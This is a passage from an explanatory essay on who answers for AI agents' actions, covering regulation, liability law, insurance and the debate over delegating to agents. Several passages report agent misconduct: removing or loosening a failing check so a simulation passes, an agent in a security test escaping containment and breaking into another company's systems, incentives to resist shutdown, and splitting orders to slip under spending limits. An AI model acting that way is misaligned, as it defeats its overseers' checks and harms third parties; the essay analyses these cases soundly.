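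NIST's work is narrower and less complete. Its *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they call for a distinct identity for each agent, minimal and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are higher, and logs that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

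A second NIST project adapts the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. Its page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed topics, but in October 2026 it had a draft outline only for predictive AI. (A September executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding, but that its frameworks often influence supervisors and procurement standards. A supplier may therefore have to follow them to win a contract.

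In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial sector, published a framework called SAFR that puts a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. MAS has since released open-source software that firms can use to experiment with SAFR, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*.

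MAS's October guidelines on AI risk set supervisory expectations for every financial institution and every kind of AI. Institutions must keep an inventory of their AI that names the people accountable, and their risk assessments must consider how much autonomy each system has, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Using AI to draft emails needs only basic policies, while using it for credit decisions needs stricter controls. MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS can consider any departure when it supervises an institution.

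These guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. They contain few specifics about agents, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what guidance to add, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

### Whether the new controls reduce losses

The companies in IMDA's case studies report savings more readily than losses avoided. Dayos cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, reports that its agent cut the work of answering a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company reports how many harmful actions its controls stopped or missed. Tomašev et al. and Baum et al. argue from theory, and the MAS guidelines have not yet taken effect.

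Companies need less evidence to rely on hard limits, such as spending caps, than on approvals or logs. A payment system that stops at €5,000 a day can't pay out €40,000, whatever the agent does, as long as the cap works. How much approvals and logs help depends on how people use them, and the tests of approval prompts on Claude Code users give reason for doubt.

A firm could test two sets of limits by randomly assigning requests to them and comparing losses and delays, but serious mistakes may be so rare that the test takes a long time. If one refund request in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a shop that handles 200 refund requests a day will see such a mistake about once every 50 days.

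## Who answers for what an agent does

Limits on an agent make serious mistakes rarer, but when one happens, somebody has to bear the loss. Courts have long experience with losses caused by employees and by machines. An agent chooses its own steps, as an employee does, but in law it is software, so it cannot pay for anything itself.

### One wrongful payment

Suppose the invoice agent works for a bookkeeping firm that pays bills for its clients, including a bakery. An email that seems to come from the bakery's flour supplier gives a new bank account number. The agent updates the supplier's record and prepares a payment of €5,040 from the bakery's money. A clerk at the firm clicks "approve", as on about 50 other prompts that day, and the money goes to a thief, who empties the account within the hour.

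The thief owes the money back, but nobody can find the thief. The bakery still owes its supplier €5,040, because paying a stranger does not settle a debt. It can look to six others for the money, directly or through the bookkeeping firm. The details depend on the country, but the usual pattern in Europe and the United States is this:

| Who might pay | Ground for a claim | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
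| The clerk, who used the agent | Approved the payment without checking the account | Many countries limit what an employer can recover from a careless employee |
| The bookkeeping firm, which deployed it | Agreed to handle the bakery's money with care | The firm may show that its checks were reasonable |
| The agent's developer | Sold an agent that changes bank details because of an email | The contract caps the developer's liability |
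| The model provider | Its model treated the email as trustworthy | The firm has no contract with it, and a fault in the model is hard to prove |
| The bank and the mail program | Carried out the payment or delivered the email | They followed valid instructions from the firm's own account |

The bakery's easiest claim is against the bookkeeping firm, because they have a contract. The firm chose the agent and gave it access to the money, and handing a task to software does not end the duty to do it carefully.

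The firm will then try to pass the loss on, but it will get little from the clerk. In Germany, for instance, an employee who was only slightly careless owes the employer nothing. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. With such a cap, if the firm pays €100 a month for the agent, it can recover at most €1,200 from the developer, even if it proves the developer was at fault. The developer may have a similar cap in its own contract with the model provider. The model provider can also argue that the developer decided which tools the model could use and whether a new account number needed a second check.

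Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. A bank that skips this check may have to refund the payment. If the bank reports a mismatch and the agent goes ahead anyway, the customer bears the loss.

The bookkeeping firm is therefore probably responsible for most of the €5,040. It knows the least about why the model relied on the email, but it alone decided that one email and one click were enough to move a client's money.

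### How the law of agency binds a firm

The law of agency, which predates software, determines when something a person does for a firm counts as the firm's own act. A principal authorises an agent to act on its behalf and under its control. The agent's acts within that authority bind the principal. Acts outside it also bind the principal if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had authority, or if the principal later accepts the deal. An employer must also pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

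In an article for Bloomberg Government, Winston Ma breaks agency down into three conditions, which are a delegated goal, freedom to choose the method, and consequences for the person who delegated. OpenClaw meets all three. By this reasoning, the firm whose procurement agent accepted a no-returns offer has to keep the paper, because the supplier dealt with an account the firm had authorised to place orders.

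Agency law only partly fits AI agents because it assumes two persons. A human agent agrees to the job, owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for exceeding their authority, either by the principal or by the other party to the deal. An AI agent does not agree to the job and owns nothing. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. The user is bound by what the program does, much as a principal is bound by a human agent, but has no agent to sue.

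Contract law already covers much of what agents do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed it. The law is less clear about when a firm can escape such a contract because its program made a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, the judges asked what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules. But when an agent chooses its steps as it goes, no programmer considered the particular deal, and a court would have to consider something else, perhaps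 what the person who set the agent's goal knew.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out reductions after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

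The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information, and Moffatt, not the chatbot, acted on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which leaves open whether a company that did take care would be liable.

California has since written the rejection of this defence into law. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the effective date as January 1, 2026.

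AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent decided alone, but it doesn't create a new ground for liability. If the bakery were in California, it would still have to show that the bookkeeping firm was careless and that this caused the loss. The firm could still present evidence about causation, what it could have foreseen and the fault of others, including the developer. The argument that nobody could have expected the loss is weak for a payment based on a forged email, since security agencies have publicly warned about such attacks, but it could succeed for a stranger failure.

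The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 spells out what courts would probably have decided anyway, and *Moffatt* supports this view. The firm advises companies to check their vendors, document how they deploy AI and allocate responsibility clearly in contracts.

### Why sanctions do not steer an agent

A bookkeeper who changes a supplier's account number because of one email knows they could be warned or dismissed for it, while an AI agent that does the same risks nothing. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this difference undermines the usual reasons for trusting someone with authority.

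DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening an accuracy setting or removing the check that reveals the problem. A scientist considering the same change would know they could be held personally responsible for it. The laboratory can retrain, restrict or switch off the agent afterwards, but those measures affect only its later actions and did not deter it from this one. Better foresight would not solve this, because an agent may correctly predict that its change will hide an error and still make it if the deployment rewards finishing.

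DeBardeleben thinks giving agents something to lose could backfire, because a system with a goal of continuing to operate has an incentive to resist shutdown or hide its defects.

Another reply is that nobody punishes autopilots or medical devices, and the law holds their makers and users responsible instead. DeBardeleben largely accepts this. But liability affects the agent only through the firm, so it prevents a bad action only if it has already led the firm to add a safeguard, such as narrower permissions or an independent check. Otherwise, it only determines who pays afterwards. In the bakery's case, the threat of a €5,040 claim could have led the bookkeeping firm to require a phone call to the supplier's old number whenever bank details change.

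The same reasoning applies to talk of agents "going rogue". In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but the agent was still pursuing the goal it had been given. As DeBardeleben points out, OpenAI had told the agent to look for advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed.

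The paper offers an argument without measurements, and it may overstate how much sanctions influence people's behaviour. A clerk who clicks through prompts can go weeks without facing any consequences. Training can also improve an agent's behaviour without giving it a stake in the outcome. Gray Swan found very different cheating rates among models that all had equally little to lose. An agent may well be more reliable than the employee it replaces, but the firm can't count on fear of consequences to keep it reliable.

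### The clerk as a crumple zone

Since nobody can sanction the agent, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, whom Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and pilots who had come to depend on automation had to take over in confusing conditions. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors.

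The bookkeeping firm's log records that the clerk approved the payment, but it may not record that the prompt displayed the new account number without showing that it had changed the day before, or that the clerk had other work to finish. The developer designed the prompt, and the firm set the workload. In Anthropic's test, reviewers refused only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands, so a firm that relies on a clerk's approval to stop bad payments should expect it to fail often.

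Whether the clerk deserves the blame depends on how much control the clerk had. A clerk with the relevant information, enough time, permission to say no and a way to stop the payment had real control, and would clearly be at fault if they recognised the forged email and approved the payment anyway. A clerk with none of these was there mainly to complete the procedure. Amazon attributed its December 2025 outage to "user error", which could mean an error by the engineer who used the agent or by whoever gave the engineer such broad permissions.

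### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this kind of empty oversight by regulating how companies design AI systems. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

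Article 14 names automation bias but only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how this duty divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Awareness is a modest goal, since developers who knew about problems with agents approved more actions without close review than those who didn't. A stop button also offers little protection when a payment takes seconds. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

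None of this helps the bakery, because paying invoices is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, which include recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Regulators enforce the Act with fines, which do not go to the victim, but a court may treat a breach as evidence of carelessness.

The duty doesn't apply to anyone yet, either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. The new dates are:

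- December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

Systems already in use by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that installs a recruitment agent in 2027 and leaves its design largely unchanged could avoid Article 14 for years. An agent's design seems unlikely to stay the same that long, since developers update agents often, but whether a new model counts as a significant design change under the Act will need to be settled.

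### Defective software as a defective product

Compensation in the EU depends more on the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that come onto the market after that date and expressly includes software. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. If a company withholds evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the product was defective. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that their later updates introduce.

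The directive is strict, but it covers only some of the losses an agent can cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. The bakery's €5,040 loss is purely financial, so the directive would not cover it even if the owner sued personally. But if a household agent deleted a family's photos, the family could claim the cost of restoring them.

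The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business, which could exclude many agents like OpenClaw. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

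### Whether a user's consent lets an agent in

The last link in the chain is the application where the agent acts, whose owner may never have agreed to deal with an agent. *Amazon v. Perplexity* tests whether the user's permission is enough. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

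The courts have disagreed. On March 9, 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the assistant, finding that it lacked Amazon's authorisation whatever the user had permitted, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Its main reason, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), was that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, the user accesses Amazon, so Perplexity probably did not break the hacking law. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. In September, the court refused Amazon's request to reinstate the ban.

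The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon has since relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September and blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On December 1, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims against Perplexity but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

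As of early December 2026, a user's consent can protect an agent's developer from a hacking claim, at least on the facts the Ninth Circuit considered, though there is no final judgment in the case. Consent does not require a website to admit the agent, and it may not protect users who agreed to terms that forbid agents.

If the agent is the user's tool, responsibility for its actions also shifts towards the user. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Amazon might now sue users instead. He also expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to help its users. If the provider does enough, he expects courts to treat it as the one acting, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

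### What each liability rule rewards

Liability rules also affect how carefully firms review an agent's work. Suppose that, without review, one in 1,000 of the bookkeeping firm's payments goes to the wrong account and costs a client €5,040. The firm can choose among four levels of review.

| Review | Cost per payment | Share of mistakes caught | Remaining harm per payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
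| None | €0.00 | 0% | €5.04 | €5.04 |
| Clicking "approve" | €0.10 | 5% | €4.79 | €4.89 |
| Checking the account | €1.00 | 70% | €1.51 | €2.51 |
| Two people checking | €3.00 | 90% | €0.50 | €3.50 |

Having one person check the account costs the firm and its clients the least in total. But if the firm never had to pay for its clients' losses, it would choose no review, which is the problem of external harm.

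Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so it bears the whole amount in the last column and has one person check the account.

Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Having one person check the account costs €1 and prevents €3.53 of expected harm, so skipping the check is careless. Adding a second person would cost another €2 and prevent only another €1.01, so the firm doesn't have to do it. The firm again has one person check the account, but its clients bear the remaining €1.51 of expected harm.

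In theory, both rules therefore lead to the same review, but negligence requires a court to find out how carefully the firm reviewed. The log records both a careful check and a thoughtless click as "approved". If the court cannot tell them apart, the firm can meet the standard with a thoughtless click that costs ten cents. Under strict liability it gains nothing from this, because it would still pay for the €4.79 of harm. Negligence can thus encourage firms to employ reviewers just to have an approval on record, and those reviewers later take the blame when the agent causes harm.

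The rules also differ in how much work they lead a firm to delegate. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about accidents in general in 1980. Suppose the agent saves €2 of labour per payment compared with a clerk who makes no mistakes. Under negligence, the firm spends €1 on the check and gains €1 by delegating. Under strict liability, delegating costs the firm €2.51 to save €2, so it leaves the work with the clerk. This is the better outcome here because delegation would cost the clients more than the firm gains.

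Contracts can move a loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in the agent costs each of 1,000 customers €60 a year, and the developer could repair it for €20,000. No customer would pay €20,000 to save €60 a year, so if the contract leaves these losses with customers, only the developer's reputation gives it a reason to act. If the developer has to cover the losses, it saves €40,000 in the first year by repairing the flaw. But if the developer covered every loss, customers would have less reason to limit the agent's access. It makes more sense for the developer to pay for losses caused by flaws in the product, and for the deploying firm to pay for those caused by poor permissions and review. Small firms can rarely negotiate these terms because they have to accept the developer's standard contract. The bakery has no say in the contract between its bookkeeper and the developer.

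### What insurers cover and exclude

The bookkeeping firm may be able to pass the loss to an insurer. Professional liability insurance usually covers clients' losses from careless work. Crime insurance may cover money lost to impersonators, but such policies often describe a thief who deceives an employee, and an AI agent is not an employee. Many older policies do not mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the policyholder unsure what they agreed to.

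Some insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies. It would apply to claims arising from almost any use of AI. Depending on the wording, a firm could lose cover for an ordinary mistake because an agent had done part of the work.

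Others sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Whether the bookkeeping firm is covered therefore depends on its policies.

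To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, which it cannot learn from public incident reports. It also needs the losses to be largely independent. Suppose 1,000 insured firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of a €50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays for about ten a year, or €500,000, and very rarely for more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and a faulty update affects them together, the average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €50 million in the other.

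Insurance can weaken a firm's reason to review an agent's actions, since the insurer pays for the mistakes. Insurers counter this by leaving part of each loss with the firm and by setting conditions. A policy might, for example, cover payments to a changed account only if someone first phoned the supplier on a known number. Such a condition would have protected the bakery better than another approval prompt. It would also turn the threat of liability into a control applied before the payment, as DeBardeleben recommends.

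### Whether liability slows useful adoption

Opponents of stricter liability argue that it would keep firms from using agents that do more good than harm. The Ninth Circuit had a similar concern about banning Perplexity's assistant. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But unlike a ban, which stops harmless uses along with harmful ones, liability makes a firm pay only when harm occurs.

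The usual reply is that liability puts a price on harm that others already bear. Strict liability kept the bookkeeping firm from delegating because an agent that saved €2 per payment cost €2.51 in checks and losses. If a better model made half as many mistakes, the cost would fall to €1.76, and the firm would delegate. The rule delays adoption until the savings exceed the harm, and it rewards developers for reaching that point sooner.

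This reply assumes that damages match the harm and that firms can insure against rare large claims. A small firm without insurance may avoid a useful agent because a single judgment could bankrupt it.

It also assumes that the law treats people's mistakes the same way. Suppose the clerk also makes mistakes, sending one payment in 4,000 to a wrong account, which costs clients an average of €1.26 per payment. With the €2 of extra labour, doing the work by hand then costs the firm and its clients €3.26 per payment, compared with €2.51 for the agent with a proper check. If the firm is strictly liable for the agent's mistakes but pays for the clerk's only when someone was careless, it compares €2 with €2.51 and keeps the clerk. The opponents are right in this case, because the agent would cost less overall. If the firm were strictly liable for both, it would compare €3.26 with €2.51 and use the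 agent.

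## The case for delegating early and the case for holding back

Liability rules affect when a firm profits from handing work to an agent. People also disagree about whether to delegate as early as possible. Companies that build agents mostly think users are too slow to delegate, while some economists and AI researchers think users are giving up too much control too soon.

The case for early delegation has four premises:

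- Agents can already handle more than people let them do.
- People learn to supervise agents by supervising them.
- Mistakes cost least while tasks are small.
- Waiting has costs of its own.

If all four are true, people should start delegating small tasks now and give agents more freedom as they gain experience.

### Whether capable agents are underused

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest one in a thousand of these turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model, Anthropic infers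 that better models were not the only cause.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are better evidence than how long an agent runs, since an agent can run for 45 minutes and produce nothing useful. But Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, and both the tool and its users were changing during those months.

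OpenAI uses "capability overhang" for the gap between heavy and typical users. According to Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, the typical power user uses about seven times the "thinking capabilities" that the typical user does. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* makes the comparison among subscribers to the same paid plan. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a "model overhang", in which AI's capabilities advance faster than its real-world impact, according to Storyboard18.

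These claims show that some people use AI much more than others, but not that the others should use it more. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that nobody can infer productivity gains from OpenAI's usage figures. OpenAI worries that 19 percent of its business users have never tried data analysis, but some of them may not need it for their jobs. All three companies also earn money when people use more AI.

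To show that agents are underused, a company would have to show that people could delegate more and still get work they would accept. That is plausible for many routine jobs, but less so for the kind of work Epoch AI tested, where no model met the standard for employees.

### What experienced Claude Code users do differently

Anthropic's study also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions.

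Anthropic concludes that experienced users now watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. If these users had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted the agent less often, but they didn't.

Interruptions could also rise just because they replace refusals. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but one who gets no prompts has to interrupt it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings started everyone with manual approval.

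Self-selection could produce the rise in auto-approval without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 5 of the 20 and 60 of the 80 soon quit, 15 of the remaining 35 auto-approve, and the share has risen from 20 to 43 percent. The experienced users in the study were unusually active. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

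Some interruptions are good supervision, but an interruption does not necessarily mean that the user caught a mistake. In 32 percent of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The study therefore suggests that people supervise differently, but not that they supervise better. To test for improvement, Anthropic could randomly assign new users to approve actions or to monitor them, follow the same people for several months, and plant errors to see who catches them. Results from programming might not apply to other fields, where, as Anthropic acknowledges, checking the work can require as much expertise as doing it.

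### What users need to know before they delegate

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests that knowledge of the work matters a great deal. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to follow.

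Experts delegated more per request and got better results. Each of their prompts led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Novices achieved success that could be verified from the transcript, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

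The comparison adjusted for the type and value of the work, but Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who writes clear instructions may look like an expert regardless of how much they know about the subject.

If the pattern is real, it complicates the idea of learning by delegating. The accountant probably learned the rules by reconciling accounts, the kind of routine work that Catalini and colleagues expect automation to reduce. Practice with an agent may teach people how to give instructions and when to step in, but not what a correct result looks like. A firm could have its experienced staff delegate early while its beginners still do some of the work by hand.

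### Small mistakes and the cost of waiting

Starting with small transactions limits how much a firm loses while it discovers an agent's flaws. Suppose an agent has a flaw that the firm notices only after 20 mistakes. The firm loses €400 if the agent handles €20 refunds, but €100,000 if it places €5,000 orders.

Starting an agent on small tasks works only if those tasks reveal its flaws. An agent that splits large orders to stay under a spending limit won't do so while all its orders are small. A firm that expands an agent's work after a good trial is therefore partly testing it again, at higher stakes.

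Most actions seem to be minor. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. Claude made the estimate by judging each action separately, so it can miss harm from a series of steps that each look harmless.

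Osborne warns that countries that use AI less may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. For a single firm, the cost of waiting depends on whether an agent would already save more than its mistakes cost. Suppose an agent would save €1,000 of labour a month. If its mistakes cost €700 a month, a six-month delay costs the firm €1,800. If its mistakes cost €1,500 a month, the same delay saves the firm €3,000, but that saving is outweighed if the firm would have learned something worth more by using the agent.

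Rapid progress in agents weakens the case for delegating early. An agent that arrives in six months may make different mistakes, so what people learn about the current one's weaknesses may go out of date, though skills such as setting clear limits should last longer. Late starters can also catch up. OpenAI reports that its lawyers, finance staff and recruiters switched to using mainly Codex around April 2026, months after its engineers, but much faster. However, they could learn from expert colleagues, whom most firms and countries lack.

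### Acemoglu's case for AI as an adviser

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, wants the industry to take a different direction. Acemoglu (2025), in *Two Models for Agentic AI*, contrasts AI that advises people with autonomous agents that decide for them. The article, which Gulf Times published in full, gives three reasons to prefer advisers:

- People learn and find purpose by making decisions, even when the advice comes from a machine.
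- Autonomous agents make it much more likely that firms will automate jobs, which would end any hope of widely shared prosperity.
- Agents can bargain more ruthlessly than people do.

The bargaining argument is the most unusual. Suppose a part costs its supplier €60 to make and is worth €100 to a buyer, so the two have €40 to share. Human negotiators might settle on €80, which gives each side €20. If the buyer instead uses an agent that is known never to pay more than €70, a supplier with no other customer has to accept a €10 profit or get nothing. But if the supplier's own agent never accepts less than €90, the two cannot make a deal.

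| | Supplier is flexible | Supplier's agent never yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is flexible** | Each gains €20 | Buyer gains €10, supplier €30 |
| **Buyer's agent never yields** | Buyer gains €30, supplier €10 | Neither gains anything |

This is the game of "chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither side can tell in advance what the other will do, one stable outcome is for each to use the unyielding agent half the time. A quarter of deals then fail, and each side gains €15 on average instead of €20. Acemoglu expects such agents to increase inequality while only some people have them, and to push every conflict to the brink once everyone does.

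The best reply is that firms choose how their agents bargain. A threat never to yield works only if the other side believes it, and a firm that keeps losing profitable deals can tell its agent to compromise. Early evidence also suggests that agents were too soft. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which an agent ran a small shop for a month, priced goods below cost and was easily talked into discounts. But it also cites experiments in which consumers represented by weaker models systematically lost money to stronger ones, which supports Acemoglu's worry about inequality.

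Advice may not solve the problem either. A human buyer advised to hold out for €70 can agree to pay more, but people who routinely accept an AI system's suggestions will bargain much as the agent would have.

Whether AI advises workers or acts in their place makes a difference to jobs. The decline in young people's employment that Catalini and colleagues cite was concentrated where people used AI mainly to replace work, as Acemoglu would expect. But an AI adviser that doubles a clerk's speed can also lead a firm to employ half as many clerks if it has no more invoices to process.

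OpenAI reaches the opposite conclusion in *AI for human agency*, which argues that people empower themselves by exploring what AI can do. Anthropic's study of expertise gives this some support. In sessions that produced code, users from other professions reached verified success 29 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people in software jobs. Many of the users from other professions might not have been able to write the code without the agent. The same agent can give people a new ability, as OpenAI emphasizes, while also taking a decision away from them, which is Acemoglu's concern.

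In August 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that anyone who still thinks AI merely parrots text has their "head in the sand", but that he also rejects the belief that everything will work out fine. In a round-table discussion, *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I. human work force*, he called it "very unrealistic" that agents would do much of the work while people supervised them, and said it would be horrible if it were realistic. The heaviest users of Codex already work somewhat like this, so his prediction now looks weaker, though his objection to such a future doesn't depend on it.

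### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) go further and would rule out fully autonomous agents altogether. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes |
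| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what input |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

They argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control, that a system able to write and run its own code beyond set limits could override human control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to outweigh these risks. They conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

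To support this, they collected statements about agents from product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy increase with autonomy, while for efficiency and assistance both risks and benefits increase. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

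The false alarm is a good argument for human control over nuclear weapons, but it is weak evidence against letting agents handle invoices on their own. The survey of claims shows how harm could grow with autonomy but doesn't measure how much it does. Risk also depends on what an agent can access, which the ranking leaves out.

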